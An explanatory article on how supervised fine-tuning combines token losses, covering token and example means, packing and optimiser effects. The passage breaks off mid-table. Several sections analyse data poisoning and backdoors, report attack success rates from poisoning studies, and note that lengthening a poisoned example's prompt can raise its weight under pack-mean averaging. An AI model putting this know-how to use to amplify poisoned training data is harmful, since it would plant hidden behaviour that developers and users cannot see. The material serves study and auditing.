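# Loss aggregation in supervised fine-tuning and the influence of small data subsets

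## How supervised fine-tuning turns token losses into one update

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model that has already learned to predict general text and train it further on examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the response they want. The training software computes an error, called the loss, for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in those responses, then combines the losses into one number that it uses to update the model. Loss aggregation is the choice of how to combine them. The choice matters because responses range from a single word to many thousands of tokens. An average over tokens puts most of the weight on long responses, while an average over examples gives a one-word answer as much weight as a long proof. A small part of a dataset can therefore affect training much more or much less than its size suggests.

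### Tokens, predictions and losses

Given a sequence of tokens, a language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* divides training into three stages: pretraining on enormous text corpora, then SFT, which the chapter also calls instruction tuning, then preference alignment, in which the model trains on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Pretraining and SFT share a loss function, cross-entropy. Since the training text supplies the correct next token, cross-entropy reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token:

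$$\ell_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the response token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With natural logarithms, a token has a loss of about 0.05 if the model gave it probability 0.95, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.10. The model always receives the correct earlier tokens as input, even where it would have written different ones, so a 400-token response yields 400 losses in a single pass.

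Some token positions don't count toward the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source tool, labels padding tokens (filler) −100, and the loss function skips every position with that label. Developers usually exclude, or "mask", the prompt as well. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model should learn to write responses and doesn't need to predict what users will ask. The masked prompt is still part of the input, so the predictions depend on it.

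A supervised token is one whose loss contributes to the update. Full-sequence loss includes both prompt and response tokens, while completion-only loss includes only response tokens. In a multi-turn conversation, the trainer can supervise every assistant reply or only the last one, with the earlier replies as context.

### One small batch

A batch is the set of examples used for one update of the model. We will use a batch of three and, to keep the arithmetic short, assume that the model gives every token within a response the same probability.

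| Example | Prompt tokens | Supervised tokens | Probability per token | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: worked solution to a mathematics problem | 100 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B: one-paragraph summary | 60 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| C: short reply that recommends a hotel | 40 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

Graphics processors (GPUs) handle a batch as a rectangular array, so shorter examples need filler tokens, called padding, to match the longest one. Including prompts, example A has 500 tokens, B has 150 and C has 50. Padding therefore adds 350 tokens to B and 450 to C, making 800 of the batch's 1,500 positions filler. Masking excludes the filler from the loss, but the GPU still spends time processing it.

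Packing avoids the waste by joining several examples into one sequence, called a pack. *Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. Random packing joins all the examples and cuts the result at the model's maximum length, which can leave an instruction at the end of one pack and its answer at the start of the next. Greedy packing sorts the examples by length and fits whole ones together. With a maximum of 600 tokens, greedy packing puts A in one pack and B and C in another.

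The software computes a gradient from the combined loss. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed. The optimiser then takes one step, moving the parameters a small distance in a direction that should lower the loss. In full fine-tuning, the optimiser can change every parameter of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights. For a weight matrix $W_0$, it trains two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to the original, giving $W_0 + BA$ (CMU lecture, 2025).

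Large batches often do not fit in memory. Gradient accumulation splits the batch into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before the optimiser takes a step. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, eight examples per device and four rounds make a batch of 32. Several GPUs can also share the batch. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), a paper on optimisers, used eight GPUs, each processing one example at a time, with eight rounds of accumulation. That makes 64 examples per update, and 782 updates for one pass through 50,000 examples.

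### Where the averaging happens

The software can average the losses within each example, pack, micro-batch or device, or once over the whole batch.

The token mean adds the losses of all 500 supervised tokens and divides by 500. C then has 2 per cent of the total weight, and the batch loss is 0.11. The example mean averages within each response, then across the three, so C has a third of the weight and the loss is 0.82. A mean of means averages within each pack, then across the two packs. This gives A half the weight, B 45 per cent and C 5 per cent, for a loss of 0.19. Under this method, C's weight depends on which response shares its pack. If C had shared a pack with A, which a limit of 600 tokens would also allow, its weight would have been 1.2 per cent.

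The multi-device training tool in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, also averages gradients across devices. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* gives an example with two devices, one with 900 supervised tokens and the other with 100. If each device averages its own losses and the system then averages the two gradients, each token in the smaller group counts nine times as much as a token in the larger one. Its remedy is to first count the supervised tokens across all devices and micro-batches, then scale each contribution by its share of that total. This produces the same gradient as averaging the loss over all supervised tokens in the batch on a single device. Gradient accumulation raises the same issue, because software can divide by the number of micro-batches or by the total number of supervised tokens in them.

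Together AI calls it wrong to average losses within each micro-batch and then across micro-batches, which is true if the trainer wants a token mean. When each micro-batch holds a single example, this method gives exactly the example mean. *SPECTRUM* (2026), a paper on self-distillation (training a model on its own output), used that arrangement and described averaging each example over its own length as an explicit choice.

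Other developers also treat the rule as a setting to adjust. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents a Tamil language model, lists loss averaging, starting weights and learning rate among the differences between its fine-tuning runs. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's developers began with a token mean, then switched to an example mean to stop long outputs from dominating the loss. They used two stages because a single stage of training had made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output.

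### Weight share, gradient share and behavioural effect

Data poisoning means inserting training examples that make a model behave in a way its trainer does not want. These examples often create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Suppose C is a poisoned example and the attacker owns the hotel. One measure of C's influence is its weight share, the fraction of the total loss coefficient that falls on it. C's weight share is 2 per cent under the token mean and a third under the example mean. Anyone who knows the example lengths, the grouping and the aggregation rule can calculate it before training starts.

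Gradient share is the fraction of the actual parameter update that comes from C, and it depends on the model's predictions. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. This size is 0.90 for a token of C and 0.05 for a token of A. *ProFit* (2026) extends this to the parameters by proving that, under a full-rank assumption, the gradient of one token's loss has a norm of at least $\gamma(1 - p)$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This lower bound does not rule out large gradients for likely tokens. If, for simplicity, each token's gradient had length exactly $1 - p$ and all of them pointed the same way, then under the token mean A would contribute 400 × 0.05 = 20 units, and B and C would contribute 9 each. The gradient share of C would be 24 per cent, about twelve times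 its weight share.

Real gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so the sizes of the parts need not add up to the size of the whole. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured the contributions of different tokens in reinforcement learning, where a reward signal also scales the gradient. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient with 409 per cent of the norm of the full gradient, and tokens above 0.8 produced one with 50 per cent. These figures do not carry over to SFT, though the direction matches what one would expect from *ProFit*. Gradient share also changes during training. Once the model gives C's tokens a probability of 0.9, each score gradient is a ninth of its earlier size, while C's weight share is unchanged.

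The behavioural effect of C is the difference between how the model behaves after the original training and how it behaves when the training is repeated without C. If fifty other examples recommend the same hotel, removing C may change very little, even though C supplied a quarter of the gradient in its batch. If C is the only example that recommends the hotel, removing it may stop the model from recommending the hotel at all. Measuring this effect directly requires one retraining per example, which *Under the Influence* (2026) notes is infeasible for large language models. Researchers therefore often use influence estimates, which use gradients to approximate the effect of a removal without retraining.

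A subset's effect on behaviour can grow even as its weight share falls. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger, although it lowered the poison's weight share. The increase was largest when the clean examples matched the poisoned ones in task and format but lacked the trigger and the unwanted trait. A simple regression model suggests that this happens because training on poisoned data alone tends to tie the trait to the task as a whole, whereas the clean examples show the same task without the trait and so leave the trigger to account for it.

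*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) provides a more ordinary example of the gap between a subset's share of the loss weight and its effect on behaviour. Sun and colleagues added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models. In a representative configuration, the poison made up about 1.8 per cent of the training tokens. The attacker's content appeared in a mean of 38.8 per cent of outputs on the targeted task across models and configurations, and in 91.5 per cent in the worst case. These attack success rates equal the behavioural effect only if a model trained without the poison would never produce the same content. The poison's share of the loss weight may also differ from 1.8 per cent, because that figure counts all training tokens and Sun and colleagues computed the loss only on completions.

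### Poisoning, auditing and values

The first of three practical questions is whether a trainer can make a model more resistant to poisoned data by choosing a different averaging rule. The formula for each rule shows what share of the weight a poisoned example gets, while poisoning experiments measure attack success. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the absolute number of poisoned examples was the dominant factor in attack success during fine-tuning, across different amounts of clean data. Such experiments vary the data, but direct evidence about the averaging rule requires runs that keep the data fixed and change the loss weights.

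Someone auditing a dataset wants to know which few examples, out of perhaps a million, shape the model. Weight shares are exact and take little compute, provided the auditor knows which aggregation rule the software actually applied. The evidence for that comes from published training recipes and reports of software faults. Influence estimates try to measure effects on the model's behaviour, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or filtered the data.

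Developers who want a small dataset to have a large effect, because it carries the values they mean to instil, need to know how little data is enough and whether its weight in the loss matters. Lambert notes that small, focused datasets can achieve strong performance in narrow domains such as chat alignment. Lambert also notes that human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, although large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. Studies that compare models trained with and without a small set of value-laden examples bear directly on how much data is enough. Controlled comparisons of averaging rules bear on whether weight matters, but where they measure only general ability, applying their results to values is an inference.

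## What the formulas show about the weight of an example

The token mean and the example mean come from the same formula with different exponents, and square-root weighting uses the exponent halfway between them. Averaging first within packs, micro-batches or devices requires a different formula.

### One formula for three rules

Suppose example $i$ has $n_i$ supervised tokens, and the trainer multiplies the loss of each one by $1/n_i^{a}$. The example's tokens together then carry a weight of $n_i \times 1/n_i^{a} = n_i^{1-a}$. If $\bar\ell_i$ is the example's average loss per token, dividing by the total weight gives

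$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{\sum_i n_i^{1-a}\,\bar\ell_i}{\sum_i n_i^{1-a}}$$

Setting $a=0$ gives the token mean, in which an example's weight is proportional to its length. Setting $a=1$ gives the example mean, in which every example has the same weight regardless of length. Square-root weighting is $a=1/2$.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (Youtu Foundation Model Team, 2026) gives this formula with an exponent $\alpha$ equal to $1-a$. The team pretrained a vision-language model with the token mean while sequences were short, then switched to square-root weighting for the last stage, where sequences run to 256,000 tokens. In that stage, an example with 16 times as many supervised tokens as another gets four times the weight. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni*, Bie, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied square-root weighting to SFT, for a model that learns to restore hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one. They multiply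 each example's summed loss by one over the square root of its number of hidden tokens, so the total again grows as $\sqrt{n}$. They divide by the sum of those inverse square roots instead of the sum of the square roots, which changes the overall size of the loss but not the examples' relative weights.

To see how much the exponent matters, take a dataset of 1,000 examples, 990 of which have responses of 100 supervised tokens. The other ten are the subset of interest, perhaps poisoned, perhaps written to instil a value. Here is their combined weight share if each has 2,000 supervised tokens, and if each has only 10:

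| Rule | $a$ | Ten examples of 2,000 tokens | Ten examples of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 0 | 16.8% | 0.10% |
| Square-root weighting | 1/2 | 4.3% | 0.32% |
| Example mean | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The ten examples make up 1 per cent of the dataset in every case. The long version of the subset has 167 times the weight of the short version under the token mean, and about 14 times under square-root weighting.

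The general relation is easiest to read as odds. If $m$ examples out of $M$ are each $r$ times as long as the rest, then

$$\frac{\text{weight of the } m}{\text{weight of the rest}}=\frac{m}{M-m}\;r^{\,1-a}$$

For the ten examples to hold half of the total weight under the token mean, $r$ must be 99, which means responses of 9,900 tokens. Reasoning traces can reach that length. Under square-root weighting, $r$ must be $99^2$, which means responses of about 980,000 tokens. Under the example mean, the ten examples cannot hold half of the weight at any length.

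Longer responses do not always help an attacker under the token mean, because the unwanted content may be a short phrase surrounded by ordinary text. Suppose the unwanted content takes up 10 tokens. If those tokens are the whole response, the ten examples give them 0.10 per cent of the weight under the token mean and 1 per cent under the example mean. If they are part of a 2,000-token response, they get a two-hundredth of the example's weight, which comes to 0.08 per cent under the token mean, 0.02 per cent under square-root weighting and 0.005 per cent under the example mean. Padding therefore barely changes the phrase's weight under the token mean, but cuts it by a factor of 200 under the example mean. The large shares in the table matter most when the unwanted behaviour is spread through the whole response, such as a style of reasoning or a consistent political slant.

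### Packs, micro-batches and devices

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, worked out what packing does to these weights. They were fine-tuning models to follow instructions about long documents. Put $M$ examples into $K$ packs, let $L_j$ be the summed loss of example $j$ over its $N_j$ supervised tokens, and let $S_k$ be the number of supervised tokens in pack $k$. If the software averages within each pack and then across packs, the loss is

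$$\mathcal{L}'=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{j\in k}L_j}{S_k}$$

Since $L_j$ is $N_j$ times the example's average loss, example $j$ in pack $k$ has a weight of

$$w_j=\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{N_j}{S_k}$$

If all examples counted equally, each would have a weight of $1/M$. With packing, examples in the same pack are weighted by length, as in a token mean, but comparisons between packs also depend on how many supervised tokens the other examples in each pack contain. To restore the example mean, Bai and colleagues multiply each $L_j$ by $K/(N_jM)$ and add the results within each pack. Averaging over packs then cancels the $K$. They attribute a gain of about 10 per cent on long-context tasks to this correction. To get the token mean instead, a trainer would multiply each $L_j$ by $K$ divided by the total number of supervised tokens.

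Suppose two packs each hold 8,000 tokens. The first contains one example, a question about a long document, with a 7,950-token prompt and a 50-token answer. The second contains 40 short exchanges, each with a 110-token prompt and a 90-token response. The mean of means weights the two packs equally, so the long example gets 50 per cent of the weight and each short exchange gets 1.25 per cent. Under the token mean, the long example would get 1.4 per cent, because it has 50 of the 3,650 response tokens. Under the example mean, it would get one forty-first, or 2.4 per cent.

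The mean of means therefore does not lie between the other two rules. Exponents between 0 and 1 give the single example a weight of 1.4 to 2.4 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take an $a$ of about 7.3. The example's large weight comes from its prompt, whose tokens have no loss of their own but take up room in the pack and keep other examples out. Someone who can add a long prompt to a poisoned example could therefore multiply its weight without changing the response, provided the trainer packs the data, masks prompts and averages by pack. Under a true token mean or example mean, a longer prompt would not change the example's weight.

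Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021) described a version of this problem in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*. They were training BERT, an earlier language model, on tasks that score whole sequences instead of tokens. A pack with one sequence counted as much as a pack with three, and they warned that the model would reach a different optimum than it would without packing. They fixed this by separating the sequences again before computing the loss.

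The derivation does not depend on the groups being packs. If each of eight devices averages over four micro-batches, and the system then averages over devices, there are 32 groups with equal weight. An example's share is $N_j/(32\,S_k)$, where $S_k$ now counts the supervised tokens in its micro-batch. In general, the mean of means multiplies a token's coefficient, relative to the token mean, by

$$\frac{\bar S}{S_k}$$

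where $\bar S$ is the average number of supervised tokens per group. In the example with two packs, $\bar S$ is 1,825, so tokens in the 50-token answer count 36.5 times as much as they should under a token mean, and tokens in the crowded pack about half as much.

The factor is 1 whenever all groups have the same number of supervised tokens. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this to explain why code written for pretraining can average the loss incorrectly in SFT. Pretraining packs are full of supervised tokens, so the counts match and the shortcut gives the token mean. Fine-tuning masks prompts of varying length, so the counts differ at almost every step and the shortcut no longer gives that mean.

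The formula also predicts which way the reported loss will move. Write $\bar\ell_k$ for the average loss per token in group $k$. Subtracting the token mean from the mean of means leaves

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\bar\ell_k-\frac{\sum_k S_k\bar\ell_k}{\sum_k S_k}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S_k,\bar\ell_k)}{\bar S}$$

so the mean of means is higher when groups with fewer supervised tokens have higher losses per token. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by two developers of fine-tuning software, reports higher training losses whenever they split a batch into more micro-batches. The proof on that page assumes that every example has the same summed loss, which forces short examples to have higher losses per token and so builds in the result. There is independent reason to expect the pattern, however. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) sorted the tokens of reasoning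 responses into 20 bins by position and found that average log probability rose steadily towards the end. Longer responses contain more of these easy late tokens, and their average loss is lower. Unsloth's loss curves came together once the developers dropped the denominator and used a plain sum, which does not depend on how the software divides the batch.

### Sums, means and the optimiser

A sum reduction adds the token losses, while a mean reduction also divides the total by the number of supervised tokens in the batch. The two give the same relative weights within a batch, because the division affects every token equally, but they differ between batches. A sum gives every token in the dataset a coefficient of 1, whereas a mean gives each token in a batch with $N_B$ supervised tokens a coefficient of $1/N_B$. Under a mean, the length of one response therefore changes the coefficient of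 every token in its batch.

The ten long examples have 16.8 per cent of the weight when the whole dataset is one batch. Their share changes if the trainer splits the dataset into 40 batches of 25 and takes a token mean in each. If the ten land in different batches, each has 2,000 of its batch's 4,400 tokens, or 45 per cent of the batch's weight, and together they have 11.4 per cent of the total coefficient over the epoch (one pass through the data). If all ten land in the same batch, they have 93 per cent of that batch's weight but only 2.3 per cent of the epoch's. With batches of one example, the token mean becomes the example mean and the ten have 1 per cent. If the trainer instead sums the token losses, or divides that sum by the same constant in every batch, the ten have 16.8 per cent however the examples are batched.

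For reinforcement learning (RL), Lambert describes a third option besides the token and example means, which is to divide by a constant maximum length that the trainer picks. In an example with responses of four and seven tokens, the example mean gives each token of the short response a gradient of 0.25 and each token of the long one 0.14. The token mean gives every token 0.18, and the constant divisor gives every token 0.14. Lambert adds that gradient accumulation can flip the balance between short and long responses, as one would expect when each micro-batch has its own divisor.

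In one experiment, the divisor had a modest effect on the trained model. Song, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, trained an 87-million-parameter model on speech that software had converted into tokens. When they grouped recordings of similar length into the same batches for the first epoch, the coefficients for the shortest recordings (roughly the bottom quarter by length) averaged 2.9 times those for the longest. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 31.86 to 31.68. The same grouping with a constant divisor did not improve perplexity. In shuffled batches, where token counts hardly varied, changing the divisor changed perplexity by 0.001. The comparison isolates the effect of the divisor, but the model was learning speech from scratch, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what to expect in SFT.

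Whether a change in the size of the loss matters depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Most trainers of language models use Adam or a relative of it. Adam keeps two running averages, or moments, as *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) explains in a discussion of gradient accumulation. For each parameter with gradient $g$, and leaving out a correction for the first few steps,

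$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}$$

Multiplying every gradient in the run by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by $c$, so Adam's step stays the same except for the effect of the tiny constant $\epsilon$. This is why switching from mean to sum need not ruin a run with Adam, even though the loss becomes thousands of times larger.

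The cancellation requires $c$ to be constant. With the common setting $\beta_2=0.999$, $v$ reflects roughly the last thousand steps, so a single batch with twice the usual scale barely changes it. That batch's contribution to $m$ doubles while the denominator stays about the same. Gradient clipping can also interfere, because it shrinks any gradient above a fixed length. When the loss is summed over thousands of tokens, nearly every gradient may exceed that limit. Clipping then gives every batch a gradient of the same length, which undoes the equal weighting of tokens across batches that the sum was supposed to provide. If the loss has a second term, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model, rescaling only the first term also changes the second term's relative importance.

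Adam's rescaling cannot cancel a change in the relative weight of examples. Suppose one example pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined push is 0.8 upwards. With equal weights it is zero, and no rescaling turns one result into the other. Song and colleagues caution, however, that loss coefficients are not ratios of updates under AdamW, a variant of Adam, because the updates also depend on the optimizer's moments.

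An experiment on averaging rules can therefore confuse a shift of weight between examples with a change in the effective step size. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) includes a control that separates the two by dividing each example's weight by the batch average. This makes the mean weight 1 in every batch and preserves the examples' relative weights.

### From weight to gradient

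Weight is only the multiplier on an example's gradient, and the gradient itself depends on length. Suppose the gradients of an example's $n$ tokens have similar size $\sigma$ and are uncorrelated, each pointing in its own direction. Squared lengths then add, so the sum has length $\sigma\sqrt n$ and the average has length $\sigma/\sqrt n$. *Combined Scaling* uses the same identity for batches, where the variance of an average of $M$ gradients is the variance of a single one divided by $M$. If the gradients all pointed the same way, the average would have length $\sigma$ regardless of $n$. Multiplying by the weight $n^{1-a}$ gives the example's total push: $n^{1-a}$ for aligned gradients and $n^{1/2-a}$ for uncorrelated ones. Relative to an example of 100 tokens, the pushes are:

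| Rule | 2,000 tokens, aligned | 2,000 tokens, uncorrelated | 10 tokens, aligned | 10 tokens, uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 20 | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Square-root weighting | 4.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Example mean | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 3.2 |

The example mean gives every example the same weight, but in the uncorrelated columns a ten-token reply contributes a gradient more than three times as large as a 100-token one. Square-root weighting makes these contributions equal in size. Real token gradients fall somewhere between the two extremes, and where they fall has to be measured. *VL Norm* (2025) builds an aggregation rule for RL on the assumption that the variance of a response's summed gradient grows in proportion to its length, as in the uncorrelated case.

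Cancellation between examples can also increase the relative influence of a small subset. Suppose the 1,000 examples have equal weight and each has a gradient of length 1. If the gradients of the 990 ordinary examples are uncorrelated, their sum has a length of about 31. If the other ten examples all teach the same thing and their gradients coincide, their sum has a length of 10. These ten examples have 1 per cent of the weight, but their summed gradient is almost a third as long as that of the other 990. This calculation is idealised, because the gradients of real fine-tuning examples do share directions. For example, they all teach the model to answer in the format of an assistant. Still, the calculation suggests why a consistent subset can have more influence than its share of the weight implies.

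A token's influence depends on the direction of its gradient as well as on its coefficient. *VCORE* (2025) derives weights for the tokens of reasoning traces from how much one small training step reduces the overall loss. To first order, a token's contribution to that reduction is the inner product of its own gradient with the gradient of the overall loss. The same expansion applies to any other quantity, such as the probability that the model recommends a particular hotel. A token can therefore have almost no effect on the overall loss but a large effect on that probability, even though its coefficient is the same in both calculations.

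An example's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the weight because the gradient also depends on the model's existing predictions. A token's gradient at the output has size $1-p$, so well-predicted tokens contribute little whatever their coefficient. If long responses hold mostly easy tokens, as the position measurements suggest, their weight under the token mean overstates their influence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to tokens in the ten long examples and 0.80 to tokens elsewhere. If we add up the gradient sizes and ignore direction, the ten examples contribute 1,000 units and the rest contribute 19,800. The ten therefore supply 4.8 per cent of the total, although they hold 16.8 per cent of the weight.

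A weight of $k$ has the same effect as $k$ copies of the example in one batch, as long as the divisor stays the same. Copies spread over several updates have a different effect, because each update changes the model and therefore the gradient of the next copy. Take one parameter, a squared-error loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. One step with a weight of 10 moves the parameter all the way to its target, while ten ordinary steps move it 65 per cent of the way, since each closes a tenth of the remaining gap. One step with a weight of 20 overshoots and ends as far from the target as it began, while 20 ordinary steps cover 88 per cent of the distance.

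Adam adds a further difference between weighting an example by $k$ and repeating it $k$ times. One gradient of size $kg$ adds $k^2g^2$ to the running average of squares, up to a constant, while $k$ separate gradients of size $g$ add about $kg^2$. The heavily weighted example therefore increases the denominator that limits its own step. Krell and colleagues had a related problem when packing doubled the number of sequences per update. They squared both decay rates, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which gives exactly the moments that two updates with the same gradient would produce. The parameters still move once instead of twice, and Krell and colleagues expected training to be comparable but not identical. Evidence about duplicated examples therefore applies only approximately to weighted examples.

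### Which rule is the principled one?

The argument for the token mean rests on maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the dataset most probable. The probability a language model assigns to a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the response's log probability is the sum of its token log probabilities. If the examples are independent, the log probability of the whole dataset is the sum over every supervised token in it. Minimising the token mean, with one fixed divisor, maximises this sum. The example mean divides each response's log probability by its length before adding, so minimising it maximises a different quantity.

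The choice of weighting can change how often a model gives short responses. If half the training responses to a prompt are 10 tokens long and begin with "Yes", and the other half are 100 tokens long and begin with "That", a model that fits the token mean perfectly starts with "Yes" half the time. Under the example mean, the first token of a short response has a coefficient of 1/10 and the first token of a long one 1/100, so the best fit starts with "Yes" 91 per cent of the time. With square-root weighting, the figure is 76 per cent. Bie and colleagues were referring to this effect when they wrote that averaging by sample "encourages brevity". They objected to the token mean because long responses dominate the gradient when lengths vary a hundredfold. Their square-root rule leaves some of both distortions.

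*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a paper on privacy, shows that when a model is trained on complete answers sampled from itself, the expected gradient of the full log likelihood is zero. This is because the expected gradient equals the gradient of the sum of all answer probabilities, which is always 1. Dividing each answer's loss by its length breaks this argument, so the expected gradient need not be zero. In the "Yes" and "That" case, a model that already matches its data would drift towards short answers. The result also requires the likelihood to cover the whole answer, including the probability of stopping.

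The weights may make no difference to a model that can fit every example. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a version of this for a squared loss in RL. The same unique policy has zero loss whatever fixed positive weight each response gets, so the weights affect only how a model with limited capacity trades one error against another. If each response is weighted by one over its length, a 100-token response adds ten times as much loss as a 1,000-token response with the same error.

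In SFT, the example weights don't matter if the dataset has one response per prompt and the model memorises every response, since each loss can then approach zero. They do matter when the same prompt has several responses, because no model can give all of them a probability of 1, and the weights determine how it divides the probability among them. Most fine-tuning sets have one response per prompt, but the weights still matter because the prompts resemble each other and trainers generally stop long before the model has memorised the data.

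The better argument for the example mean is that likelihood may be the wrong target. Maximum likelihood makes sense when the data comes from the distribution that the model should imitate, but fine-tuning data is usually a mixture that developers chose deliberately, such as a set number of mathematics problems and a set number of refusals. If they chose the proportions by counting examples, the token mean changes those proportions and gives most of the weight to the category with the longest responses. The 2,000 tokens of one proof are also not 2,000 separate pieces of evidence about how to behave, so a developer who treats each demonstration as one piece of evidence has a reason to weight all demonstrations equally.

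Much of the published debate concerns RL, and only part of it applies to SFT. *Learning When to Think* (2026), which trains a model to choose between brief and extended reasoning, adopts the token mean because the example mean weakens the gradient on each token of long responses, which handle the hardest problems. That objection also applies to SFT. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL for language models, warns that the averaging rule can lead one run to concise answers and another to rambling ones. In RL, though, a response can have a negative score, and the example mean then gives each token of a wrong answer a smaller penalty the longer the answer is. This effect doesn't occur in SFT, which has no such penalty because it treats every response as something to imitate.

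*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents by RL, describes a problem that also applies to supervised fine-tuning. A single agent run may be split into several training samples for incidental reasons, such as a change in how the software splits text into tokens, and the example mean gives more weight to runs that yield more samples. The paper describes the token mean as more principled in theory, but reports that batches with many long, negatively scored samples could make it unstable late in training. The method it adopts pools all the tokens of a run and gives every run equal weight.

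What counts as one example is also ambiguous in fine-tuning. Lambert notes that a trainer can unroll a conversation into several samples, each with one assistant reply to predict. A conversation with ten replies then counts ten times under the example mean instead of once. The token mean gives the conversation the same weight either way, as long as each reply counts once. However, the token mean depends on the tokeniser. If the tokeniser splits Tamil into more tokens than English, a Tamil response gets more weight than its English translation.

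The example mean is the only rule in the family that guarantees that $m$ examples out of $M$ never hold more than $m/M$ of the weight, however long they are. This limit is useful to a trainer who distrusts some of the data, but it depends on what counts as an example. If outsiders contribute whole conversations and the software unrolls each one into several examples, a contributor can raise $m$ by adding turns.

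## Controlled comparisons of averaging rules, packing and masking

The formulas determine how much weight an example gets, but measuring how much that weight affects the trained model requires an experiment. The cleanest design trains two models on the same data and changes only the averaging rule. Few researchers have done this for supervised fine-tuning, so some of the best-controlled evidence comes from pretraining and speech models.

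### Square-root weighting and the batch divisor

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026) compared square-root weighting with the token mean at its longest sequence length, 256,000 tokens, training each variant on 100 billion tokens. Both averaged 61.90 on text benchmarks. Square-root weighting scored 0.20 points higher on knowledge, but 0.07 lower on mathematics and reasoning and 0.29 lower on code. It raised the vision-language average from 61.81 to 62.54, almost entirely because scores on grounding, in which the model has to locate something in an image, rose by 3.93 points. No other vision-language category changed by more than 0.25.

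The answer to a grounding question is usually a few coordinates, so square-root weighting probably raised the weight of grounding examples. That can't fully explain the grounding gains, because answers to other questions about images are often short too, and those scores barely changed. The team notes that the comparison does not identify which lengths produced the gains. It also reports no repeat runs, so the differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the grounding results, which include gains of 9.20, 4.78 and 4.61 points on three separate tests.

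Although long examples received less weight in this experiment, scores on inputs above 32,000 tokens rose by an average of 0.46 points. However, the model was still in pretraining and saw a far broader mixture of data than a typical fine-tuning set contains.

Song and colleagues' speech-token study, published in September 2026, is much smaller but has better statistics. They trained each main condition eight times, using a different random seed for the model's starting weights each time. On average, the grouping by length described earlier changed perplexity by −0.175 with a per-batch divisor and by +0.024 with a constant one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between these two changes had the same sign for all eight seeds. Within a single condition, perplexity varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so one pair of runs would have been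 weak evidence for a difference of 0.175.

Song and colleagues repeated the grouping experiment with two other tokenisers, whose sequences vary less in length. The standard deviation of length was 8 per cent of the mean for one and 3 per cent for the other, compared with 31 per cent for the first tokeniser. Grouping changed perplexity by only −0.001 and +0.015 respectively. This pattern follows from the algebra, because batches have nearly equal token counts when sequence lengths vary little. Responses in a fine-tuning set often vary in length far more than these recordings do, so the effect could be larger there.

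In this experiment, the benefit of grouping the data by length depended on the extra weight that grouping gave to tokens in short recordings. A developer who tried only the usual divisor would have missed this and concluded that the grouping itself helps the model learn.

### Long documents and long answers

Two older studies did use supervised fine-tuning, and they seem to recommend opposite rules. In *LongAlign*, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10,000 examples about long documents, mixed with ordinary chats. They trained both models without packing, with packing and a mean of pack means, and with packing and weights that restore the example mean. Their main test, LongBench-Chat, has 50 requests about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or words, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10. The other columns use a scale of 0 to 100, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general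 knowledge.

| Model and method | LongBench-Chat | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, no packing | 5.87 | 65.4 | 45.0 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
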